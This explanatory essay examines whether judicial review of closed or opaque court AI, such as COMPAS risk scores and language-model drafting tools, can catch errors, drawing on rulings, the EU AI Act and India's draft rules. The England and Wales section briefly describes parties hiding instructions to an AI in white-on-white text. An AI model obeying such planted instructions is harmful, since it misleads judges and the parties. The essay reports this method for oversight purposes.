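# Human supervision as a safeguard when courts use closed AI systems

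## Closed AI systems in court and the idea of a human check

Courts use artificial intelligence to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, search case law, summarise files and draft judgments. Private companies sell many of these systems and keep their design secret. The usual safeguard is human supervision, in which a judge reviews the system's output, may reject it, and still makes the decision. The strength of this safeguard depends partly on what a judge can tell about an output without seeing how the system produced it.

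Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted a risk assessment product called COMPAS in 2012, and its results may appear in the report a judge receives before sentencing. Suppose the report rates a burglar as a high risk for future violence. The judge can read the man's record, listen to him and question his lawyer, but cannot find out how much his age or schooling added to the rating, because the company that makes COMPAS treats the formula as a trade secret. A similar problem arises when a judge receives a draft judgment from a language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned in a very large body of writing. The judge can read the whole draft and still not know why the model relied on one precedent and not another.

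### Closed and opaque systems

Closed and opaque AI systems present judges with different obstacles. A closed system is one whose training data, internal workings or test records the court is not allowed to inspect, usually because a vendor keeps them secret. An opaque system is one whose outputs people cannot trace to understandable reasons, even with full access to the system.

COMPAS is closed but probably not very opaque. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment and judging, notes that the company selling it provides limited documentation. But researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found something close to a linear formula, which multiplies each fact about a person by a weight and adds up the results. If the company released the weights, a clerk with a calculator could probably reproduce a score.

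The reverse case is a neural network whose developer has published all its parameters, as some developers of large language models have done. Anyone can run such a model on their own computer and record every multiplication, but nobody can tell from those billions of numbers why a draft judgment favours the landlord. The model is therefore opaque even though its workings are open to inspection. It may also be partly closed, since developers who publish parameters often withhold the training data.

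A system can also be neither closed nor opaque. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American tool for pretrial release decisions, uses nine factors with small whole-number weights that anyone can read. Its designers apparently estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded them to make scoring easy. ChatGPT is both closed and opaque. Its maker does not disclose the training data or the parameters of the models behind it, and disclosing them would not make the answers traceable.

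Secrecy and opacity need different remedies. Secrecy results from somebody's decision, and a contract, statute or court order can reverse it. No order can make an opaque model intelligible, so a court that objects to opacity has to choose another method or find some other ground for trust. In June 2026, India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts that address both problems. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026), the draft addresses opacity by requiring every system to be able to provide an explanation of how it reached an output, in terms that judges, court staff and litigants can understand. A separate register would record each system's purpose, version updates and technical details, which bears on secrecy, although the draft leaves open whether the public could read it.

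### Levels of access

Secrecy also comes in degrees. A court may stand in any of five positions towards a system it uses:

1. **The output alone.** The judge sees a score or a paragraph in a report. Somebody else entered the data, and the judge cannot change an input to see what happens.
2. **The ability to query.** The court can feed in its own questions or cases and compare the answers. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit did this informally in 2024, when he put questions about the meaning of a legal phrase to three language models, ten times each. The answers varied from run to run, as Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, recount in their comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States.
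3. **Vendor documents.** The court receives manuals, lists of inputs or the company's own accuracy studies. The company chooses what goes into them.
4. **Confidential inspection.** An expert or a public body examines the code, data or test records under a duty of secrecy, and the judge learns the conclusions.
5. **Full ownership.** The court holds the system and its records. The state court of Rio de Janeiro, for example, developed its own drafting assistant, ASSIS, which works from the case file and existing case law.

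A court's ownership of an AI system can be incomplete. In Shenzhen, the intermediate court assigned eleven judges full-time to build a system with a technology company. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) that the developers started from an existing Chinese language model and trained it further on statutes, judgments and legal scholarship. A court in that position can know everything about the material it added but rather little about the underlying model. Each step up the list lets a court examine more, but even the last one does not make an opaque system transparent.

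### Risk scores

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or do some other specified thing. Judges see these scores when deciding bail, sentencing and parole. A program computes a probability from recorded facts, such as age, current charges and past convictions, then usually converts it into a label. Someone has to decide whether "high risk" begins at, say, 20 or 45 percent, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a normative choice that the data cannot settle. A judge who sees only the label cannot tell from it which threshold was chosen.

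COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the best-known product of this kind. Northpointe created it in 1998, then merged with other justice-software firms in 2017 to become Equivant, which sells it today. New York, Wisconsin, California and Broward County in Florida have all used it. Its designers meant it for planning rehabilitation, but its use later spread to sentencing. It has separate scales for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

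Northpointe's guide for practitioners, from 2015, names the ingredients. For the violence scale it even gives the shape of the formula, which in simplified notation is:

score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocational and educational problems) + w₅(history of noncompliance)

An older person, or one whose first arrest came late, therefore scores lower. The company says each weight reflects how strongly the item correlated with violent reoffending in its own study data. It did not publish the weights, so a judge can know which items go into the score but not how much each one counts. That is enough information to spot a wrong birth date, but not to recompute the score. In its 2016 *Loomis* ruling, Wisconsin's Supreme Court still allowed sentencing judges to consider the scores, provided that written warnings accompany them.

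Most such tools are AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the majority of instruments in use rely on older statistical techniques, and they found only one real application of more advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the results of many decision trees (a "random forest"). For risk scores, secrecy is therefore currently a more common obstacle than opacity.

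The United States relies on these tools far more than the other countries considered here. Ferrari and colleagues cite a mapping project that found pretrial risk tools in all but four states. In Brazil, Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice issued in March 2025, forbids courts to use AI to predict crime or reoffending from personality traits or behavioural profiles. India's draft would ban risk scoring and predictive profiling of individuals outright. Chinese courts use a different kind of prediction. Software in the national Same Type Case Reference system searches past judgments for similar cases and can suggest an outcome and calculate an expected sentence.

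### Research, summaries and drafts

Language models have brought AI into the everyday work of judges. Courts use them to find cases, summarize long files, build timelines and write passages of reasoning.

Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed US federal judges in late 2025 with the New York City Bar Association. They approached 502 randomly selected judges and 112 responded, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most frequent use for 30 percent of the users and document review for 15.5 percent. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* puts the share who use it to inform or make decisions, or to edit and draft documents, below 5 percent.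 Nearly four out of five judges in the sample did not respond, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to, so the true rate of use could well be lower.

In the same survey, the tools judges used most were Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research (38.4 percent) and ChatGPT (28.6 percent), as the law firm Reed Smith reports in *Live from judicial orbit*. Both are commercial products that leave a judge at the second level of access, perhaps with some vendor documents. State courts are also buying AI tools. Learned Hand, a start-up that makes one for judges, says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a pilot in March 2026.

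Brazilian judges took up ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their own, often through personal subscriptions, while their courts built official tools. Besides ASSIS, these include Logos, which helps prepare draft rulings at the Superior Court of Justice, and MARIA, which writes summaries and headnotes for the Supreme Court. In China, the Shenzhen system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, two years after its launch. The Supreme People's Court has since built it into a national platform, and 23 courts are testing it before a general rollout.

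Indian courts have so far kept their use of AI closer to clerical work. In February 2026, PIB, the Indian government's press office, reported that the Supreme Court transcribes hearings by machine, has people check the transcripts, and translates its judgments into 18 Indian languages. The draft regulations would also allow AI in case management and scheduling, but they were still a draft in late November, when the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) discussed them. In England and Wales, judges have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work devices since 2025, under guidance from the judiciary. Lawyers there are responsible for verifying AI-generated material but generally don't have to disclose that they used AI.

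### Software that produces evidence

Sometimes the machine's output is itself evidence. A program may estimate whether a suspect's DNA is present in a mixed sample, or match a face on a video to a photograph. A party usually submits this output, so the judge must decide whether to admit it before anyone weighs it.

In 2025, American rulemakers proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would essentially hold machine-generated evidence to the standard that already applies to expert witnesses. The judiciary's wider effort to write rules for AI has since met resistance, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the effort. In Shanghai, police, prosecutors and courts have jointly developed System 206 since 2017 to help judges find facts and authenticate evidence in criminal cases. Ferrari and colleagues cite studies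 suggesting that it has been used mostly in simple, high-volume cases.

It is not always clear where desk work ends. Some Brazilian judges use general-purpose chatbots to compare witness statements and look for inconsistencies, which goes beyond summarising evidence towards assessing it. India's draft would forbid the use of AI to determine a witness's credibility.

### What human review is for

Human review means that a person checks an AI output before it takes effect and may reject it. Lawyers and engineers also call this a "human in the loop". Court rules include it for three purposes, and the Indian draft contains all three.

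One purpose of human supervision is to catch errors. Court officers in India would have to verify every AI output before using it, although an officer could skip the check by recording the reasons in writing. Brazil's resolution also requires human review before AI-generated text enters a decision.

Review should also keep authority with a judge. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes India's draft rule that "no judicial outcome shall be reached through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone." This purpose applies even if the judge is no more accurate than the machine, because the law gives the power to decide to a judicial officer. Brazil's resolution accordingly forbids judges even to ask a generative system what the outcome should be.

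Human review also makes someone responsible for the result. Under the Indian draft, judicial officers bear full responsibility. Chinese judges are already responsible for the quality of their cases for life, and the Supreme People's Court has said this will remain so however far the technology develops.

A check can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Brazilian judges issue an average of about 8.6 final rulings per working day. A judge who signs a machine-written draft after a glance has taken responsibility for it and formally exercised authority, but may not have caught any errors. A judge's authority can also be weakened. FaXin, a national legal model that China's Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, sends an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. Ferrari and colleagues add that the record counts in the judge's performance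 review. The judge may still override the recommendation, but at some personal risk.

The Shenzhen court tries to protect the judge's authority by having the judge reach a preliminary decision before the model drafts reasons for it. The judge then edits the draft. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty judges and developers there, told Yicai he worries that fluent reasons for a first impression may reinforce a mistake the judge would have noticed while writing the reasons unaided. He calls this an echo of bias but concedes that there is not yet enough evidence for it.

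A judge can have authority over an AI system, and answer for its use, without knowing how it was built. Whether the judge can catch the system's errors depends on what the judge can see, which varies by task. If a draft contains a citation, the judge can look up the case even if the vendor keeps the system secret. A risk score cannot be checked this way because it predicts a future event, which may never have the chance to happen if the judge keeps the person in custody. A DNA estimate is harder to check than a citation but easier than a risk score, because another laboratory may be able to repeat the analysis with different software. For which of these tasks must somebody inspect the system before a judge's review can catch its errors?

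## What the law asks of the reviewing judge

Rules on AI in courts require judges to understand a system's limits, verify its output, give their own reasons, or set the output aside when it is wrong. Judges can fulfil some of these duties with only the case file. Others require information that the vendor holds, and judges could not fulfil one or two of them even if the vendor disclosed everything. The best-known ruling on this concerns COMPAS and its secret formula.

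### *Loomis* and the written warnings

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

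Loomis argued on appeal that the score violated his right to due process. He said that the secret formula kept him from checking that the court had sentenced him on accurate information, that the score described a group of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments without a dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

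On accuracy, the majority answered that Loomis could check the information used to produce his scores. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he could correct any that were wrong. He also had the same scores as the judge and could argue that other facts contradicted them. This is a fair answer about the inputs, but checking them would not reveal a wrong weight in the formula.

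Secrecy even prevented the court from finding out how COMPAS uses a person's sex. Loomis thought the program counted being male as a risk factor. The State thought it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court never established who was right, but it approved the use of sex, reasoning that it makes predictions more accurate. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could have settled the point and had asked to file a brief about the product, but the court refused. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the refusal a mistake. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and that few answers were available.

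Besides the limits on using the score, the written warning that must accompany it should cover these points:

- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
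- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Publishing the COMPAS formula would end the secrecy, but the score would still describe a group. Wisconsin could have found out how well COMPAS worked there without the formula, because a validation study compares scores with later offences, and the state had access to records of both. New York and California had already carried out such studies. The judge therefore lacked some of the information because Wisconsin had not yet done a study of its own.

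### A warning without an error rate

These warnings are weak because they include no error rate. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions learns to trust the score less, but not how much less or for which defendants. The judge could ignore the score, discount it slightly or use it as before, and still have heeded the warning.

The opinion contains figures that the court could have put into the warning. One footnote cites a summary of studies that put the predictive validity of COMPAS between 0.50 and 0.73, which the summary describes as moderate. Researchers usually calculate such a figure by pairing people who reoffended with people who did not and counting how often the tool gives the reoffender the higher score, so 0.50 is no better than chance. California's 2010 study found 0.70 for general reoffending, which meets the conventional standard, but the violence scale fell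 short of it, and prosecutors had cited Loomis's violence score against him. Abrahamson also mentions a study in which four facts that a judge can find in an ordinary file (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

A simpler number would help a judge more, namely the share of defendants with a high score who go on to commit another offence. If that share were 60 percent in Wisconsin, the judge would know that a high score misleads in about 40 cases out of 100, and could weigh it against the rest of the evidence. The judge still couldn't tell whether a particular defendant was one of the 40, and publishing the formula probably wouldn't help much with that. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not register. A reviewer can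 expect exceptions from that figure but can't use it to identify them.

In the court's defence, the research in 2016 was thin and contradictory, and the majority wanted the warnings updated as better data arrived. It also admitted that it could not judge the scientific reliability of the studies it cited. A busy trial judge is unlikely to be better placed to do so. Abrahamson would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would have given appeal courts something to review, but it would also have required trial judges to make an assessment that the state's highest court had just said it could not make.

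### The rule that the score may not be determinative

Under the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's ruling, judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may use it when deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be "determinative." They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, which they can do without knowing anything about the software.

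The word "determinative" is harder to apply. It could mean that the score may not be the only basis for the decision. On that reading, a judge who is undecided about probation may let the score settle the matter, as long as other reasons support the same decision. It could also mean that the judge must have been willing to make the same decision without the score. A judge who follows this reading strictly can never let the score change an outcome, so it is unclear why the report includes it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. She took "rely" to mean depending on the score, which still doesn't settle whether the score may decide a close case.

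The trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. They concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, although the judge had cited it when ruling out probation. The rule therefore depends on judges' own accounts of what influenced them. Vendor disclosure would not make those accounts more reliable, because the uncertainty is about the judge's reasoning rather than the program.

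### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements for human oversight of AI systems used in courts, but they do not apply yet. An annex lists uses that count as high-risk and are therefore subject to the act's strictest duties. The list includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

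A vendor may also be able to exempt its product from the high-risk category. Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. The vendor makes this assessment itself but must document its reasoning and register the system. A company selling a tool that summarises case files might well describe this as preparation, even though a judge may never learn of a document the summary left out. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption, so a product like COMPAS would be high-risk if an EU court used it. The act separately bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime.

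Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. Article 26 requires the body deploying the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties fall on vendors and on the courts or ministries that deploy the systems. An individual judge who accepted every recommendation would probably not breach Article 14, provided that the system and the training had made it possible to do otherwise.

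A judge can disregard an output and keep automation bias in mind without access to the system. But to understand the system's limitations, the judge depends on the instructions that Article 13 requires the vendor to supply. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and by what measure, and describe known circumstances in which it may fail. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the training data. The judge would then at least have a figure for accuracy, which would fill the gap in the *Loomis* warnings.

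The figure would still come from the vendor. The fuller technical documentation goes to national authorities and, where one is involved, to an outside body that certifies products. The act does not require such a body for court systems, whose vendors assess their own compliance, so a judge would usually work from documents that nobody independent had checked before the product went on sale.

The requirement to notice malfunctions is more demanding. If a program overstates the risk for young women by a few points, each score will look plausible on its own. The error becomes visible only when someone compares many scores with what later happened, and a judge who sees one defendant at a time cannot make that comparison. Publishing the formula would make the comparison easier to explain but would not replace it.

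A court that turns a general-purpose product into a high-risk system may become its legal "provider", with a vendor's duties. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), newly lists what the original company must then do for the court. It must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. A court building its own drafting assistant would therefore have better access than most buyers. But the company is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system, and makers of general chatbots have an obvious reason to put that in their terms.

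The same amending law postponed the high-risk rules for uses listed in the annex, including those in courts, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision as the reasons. Older systems may have longer, because the original act gave existing systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. The amendment clarified which products qualify for this grace period.

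Until then, the duty that mainly applies to courts is the act's general one on AI literacy, which the amendment also weakened. Vendors and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge. Now they must take measures to support the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A court could therefore meet the duty by sending its judges on a course, even if some of them still did not understand the error rates of the tool they use.

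### When a score counts as the decision

Under EU data protection law, the question is whether a person really made the decision. In the leading case, a lender refused a loan to a woman who had been scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret.

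Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads to a refusal.

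The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, a rejected applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which doesn't know how the score was calculated. The agency knows, but wouldn't have to explain because it hadn't made the decision. A person reviewing a closed system's output is in much the same position as the lender, because they don't know how the output was produced.

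The ruling does not directly settle what happens in a courtroom. It concerned a private contract, while data processing in criminal cases falls under a separate EU directive that has its own restriction on purely automated decisions. Unlike most loan officers, judges also hear from the person affected and must give reasons. The Court also did not say how often a person must depart from a score before the decision becomes their own.

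Even so, the test differs usefully from the one in *Loomis*. Wisconsin's justices accepted a judge's statement about a single sentence, while the Court of Justice looked at what lenders do across many applications. To apply its approach to a court, someone would have to count how often judges override a score by departing from its recommendation. The court holds those records and can count overrides without anything from the vendor. A low override rate would not prove that judges defer to the machine, since they may agree with it, but it would justify a closer look.

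### India's draft: definitions and duties

India's draft restricts opaque systems more than the AI Act does. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) appeared on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 20 June. They were apparently still a draft in late November. Even after adoption, they would bind the Supreme Court or the courts under a particular High Court only once the Chief Justice concerned had set a date.

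The draft defines a "Black Box" as an AI system, typically one using deep learning, whose internal processes are not transparent, comprehensible or explainable by rules or factors "accessible to the user or affected person." This definition seems to cover neural networks, because no one can state their rules, and may also cover secret formulas, because the judge has no access to them.

"Explainability" means that a system can, on request, describe in non-technical terms the reasoning, factors, weightings and process behind an output. A vendor could make a secret linear formula meet this standard by releasing the weights. A language model will readily describe its reasoning when asked, but the definition includes no way to check that the description is true, so someone who receives only the explanation cannot tell whether the system meets the standard.

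The third definition, "Human-in-the-Loop", makes human review and verification mandatory but does not specify what verification involves. It is fairly obvious how to verify a citation, but not how to verify an estimate of what someone will do next year. The draft avoids the latter problem by banning risk scores.

Regulation 20 forbids AI systems from adjudicating or sentencing without Human-in-the-Loop review, and judges must treat the output as advice and evaluate the matter independently. Regulation 40 gives the supervising officer full discretion to accept, modify or reject an output. A judge can exercise that discretion without inspecting the system, but may not be able to do so with much confidence.

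Regulation 8 makes officers solely accountable for decisions they make with AI assistance. They may not excuse a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful" decision by saying that the AI system was a black box or that it hallucinated, meaning that it produced a plausible but false statement. It is reasonable to hold officers accountable for palpable errors because they can see them, but it is harder to say who is to blame for hidden ones.

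### Restriction or ban?

The draft's two rules for opaque systems are not fully consistent. Regulation 7(3) calls for heightened scrutiny of such systems and says courts should restrict them in high-risk applications affecting liberty or any lawful right. A restriction normally still allows some use. Regulation 20(1)(e), however, forbids undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable systems in any court process that may "materially affect" a party's rights or liberty. A Chief Justice may relax most of the other provisions, but no authority may relax this ban.

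The ban and Regulation 7(3) can be reconciled by treating the ban as the stronger rule. Regulation 7(3) would then govern the uses the ban does not cover, such as one that affects a right only slightly or affects someone who is not a party. But the draft also permits AI for legal research and for summarising documents, and it mentions both tasks in its definition of large language models, which are opaque. Suppose a judge asks such a model to summarise the file before a bail hearing. The hearing plainly affects liberty, and if the summary may do so too, the ban forbids a use that Regulation 19 allows.

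A court could avoid this by reading "materially affect" narrowly, so that it covers only outputs that recommend a result. That would allow research and summary tools, but the judge would have to know in advance that a summary could not influence the outcome. A summary that leaves out the defendant's medical condition may affect the outcome because nobody notices the omission. The broad reading makes the ban very strict and would exclude most current language models from serious cases, while the narrow reading leaves judges with the problem the ban was supposed to solve. The final text should make clear which reading is intended.

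### The power to skip verification

Regulation 8(3) requires reasonable care to verify the accuracy of AI output before anyone uses it. The responsible officer may skip verification by recording reasons in writing. The draft does not specify what counts as a good reason. Urgency might count, as might a long record of reliable output from the same tool. An officer could also write that verification is impossible because the system is a black box, even though that is the strongest reason for caution. Regulation 8 does not require the officer to show these reasons to the parties.

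Other provisions probably limit this power. The draft requires Human-in-the-Loop review for adjudication and sentencing, and its definition of that review includes mandatory verification. An officer who skipped verification there would be breaking an absolute prohibition. The exception seems to apply more broadly to research, translation and summaries, where a mistake can still reach the judgment. The draft separately treats administrative tools as verified once the court's AI secretariat has certified their reliability. That is easier to defend, because it replaces a check on each output with a test of the tool. The draft's audit and procurement rules likewise assign inspection of vendors' systems to administrators, not to the judge hearing the case.

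### England and Wales

The English judiciary relies on guidance and approved tools. Its lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, issued a position statement on 9 October 2026. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. Unlike the Indian draft, the statement as Rose reports it does not allow anyone to skip this check. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* commits the judiciary to using AI to support judges' decisions, not replace them. Scottish Legal News adds in *England* that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's assessment of the evidence, and that a central steering group will examine new tools before judges can use them.

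The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) sets out the day-to-day duties. Judges must check the accuracy of information before relying on it and always read the underlying documents. The guidance recommends using AI to remind judges of material they would recognise as correct, and advises against using it to find new information they cannot verify. Judges can follow this guidance with a closed system because they compare its output with something outside it. However, a summary saves less time for a judge who reads the whole file anyway.

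The guidance also tells judges to bear in mind errors and biases from the training data, and the need to correct them. A judge may recognise a stereotype in a paragraph, and the judiciary's handbook on equal treatment can help with that, but it is hard to correct for a dataset one has never seen. The guidance says only that current models "appear" to have learned from material on the internet, and that their answers about the law often lean towards American and historic law.

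It mentions one danger unrelated to vendors. A party can hide instructions for the system in a document as white text on a white background, which a computer can read but a person can't see. A judge who reads the same file as the system may therefore miss text that the system read. Fully open software would not prevent this, though a search for hidden text might.

### Brazil, Colombia and UNESCO

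Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 bans AI systems in courts if they prevent people from reviewing the results or make users depend on results they cannot change. Judges may use commercial language models as an aid, but must guide them, interpret and verify what they produce, and take full responsibility for the decision. The rule guarantees that a judge can change the text, but the judge may still lack the information to know when to do so.

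A judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. He put legal questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in his judgment. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had used his own reasoning, not the chatbot's, to reach and justify the decision. The Court also called on judges to be open about their use of such tools, verify the information and protect private data. It could examine what the judge had done because he had disclosed the exchange, which would not otherwise have been apparent from the judgment.

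UNESCO's non-binding 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals distinguish between what a judge should do and what the institution should do, a distinction that several of the binding rules blur. Under the guidelines, judges should know roughly how a tool works and where it fails, and check its output. Court administrations should assess systems before adopting them and monitor them afterwards. This division seems more realistic, because a single judge can find out little about a product from one case.

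### Duties and the access they presuppose

| Duty | Example | What the judge needs | Would it be enough to open the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the facts behind a score | Supreme Court of Wisconsin | A list of the inputs and the person's record | Inspection is unnecessary |
| Give independent reasons | Supreme Court of Wisconsin | The case file | Inspection is unnecessary |
| Give a score its proper weight | Supreme Court of Wisconsin | Error rates for the local population | No, somebody must also study outcomes |
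| Understand a system's limitations | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Vendor documents, preferably with independent tests | It would help, but testing is still necessary |
| Disregard or reject an output | EU AI Act; Supreme Court of India | Authority to do so, and some sign that the output is wrong | Only if inspection reveals the error |
| Obtain an explanation with factors and weights | Supreme Court of India | The formula or an equivalent account | Yes for a simple formula, no for an opaque model |
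| Verify a citation or summary | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | Legal databases and the original documents | Inspection is unnecessary |
| Correct for bias in training data | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | Knowledge of the data, or tests across many cases | Only in part |

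## When a human check makes a decision more accurate

Rules that require judges to review AI output are based on the assumption that review removes more errors than it adds. A judge who overrides a system may correct an error or introduce one. Which happens more often depends on how accurate the system is and on whether the judge has information about the case that the system lacks.

### What a judge can add

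Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the influences on a prediction into three kinds: recorded facts (X), unrecorded facts (U) and noise (ε). The software's prediction depends only on recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge has these facts too, and may also notice unrecorded ones, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's demeanour, also affects the judge's prediction but is little or no guide to future behaviour.

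A judge can therefore improve on the software by using U or by making better use of X. For example, a tool may only count previous convictions, while a judge who reads the record sees that they all date from one summer. A judge with neither advantage can differ from the software only because of noise, so overriding it will usually make the decision worse.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a useful fact that a formula doesn't take into account. A formula may be right to predict, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In court, the equivalent might be a medical report showing that a burglar can no longer climb stairs. The risk is that people also override predictions when no such fact justifies it.

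Noise in judges' decisions can outweigh what they gain from unrecorded facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate judges' bail decisions. In simulations, the model reduced crime more than the judges did. It had copied how judges usually weigh the recorded facts, but it could not copy their reactions to anything outside the data. Those reactions therefore seem to have done more harm than good overall, although some judges may have used unrecorded facts well.

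*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much information people's decisions contain that an AI system has not used. If that amount were close to zero in a particular court, human review there could still serve other purposes but would not make decisions more accurate.

### The break-even point

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and the judge either accepts or reverses each one. Three numbers then determine the result:

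- *a* is the share of the system's outputs that are correct.
- *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the judge wrongly overrides.

The correct decisions after review are the correct outputs the judge left alone plus the wrong ones the judge reversed:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review helps if the gain, (1 − a)d, is larger than the loss, af. Rearranged, the condition is:

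d / f > a / (1 − a)

Take 1,000 cases and a system that is right in 85 percent of them. A judge who catches 40 percent of the 150 errors gains 60 correct decisions, and must therefore wrongly override fewer than 60 of the 850 correct outputs. If the judge overrides 10 percent of them, 85 correct decisions are lost and accuracy falls from 85 to 82.5 percent. The margin shrinks quickly as systems improve:

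| System accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors caught if d = 40% | Wrongful overrides must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 120 of 700 (17.1%) |
| 85% | 150 | 60 | 60 of 850 (7.1%) |
| 97% | 30 | 12 | 12 of 970 (1.2%) |

Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the judge's overrides are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove an equivalent condition for any combination of human and machine judgment. The condition is hard to meet when errors are rare. If a judge doubts 40 percent of wrong outputs and only 5 percent of correct ones, those doubts are quite informative. But if the system is 97 percent accurate and the judge acts on every doubt, then in 1,000 outputs 12 overrides would be right and about 49 wrong.

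Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this problem with signal detection theory, which calls *d* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The theory distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how readily they object. A general warning, like the one Wisconsin attaches to COMPAS scores, may change only how readily they object. If an AI system is 85 percent accurate, a judge who catches 40 percent of its errors and wrongly overrides 4 percent of its correct outputs adds 26 correct decisions per 1,000. If a warning raises those rates to 50 and 10 percent, the judge catches more errors, but review now produces 10 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than accepting every output.

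### What experiments have found

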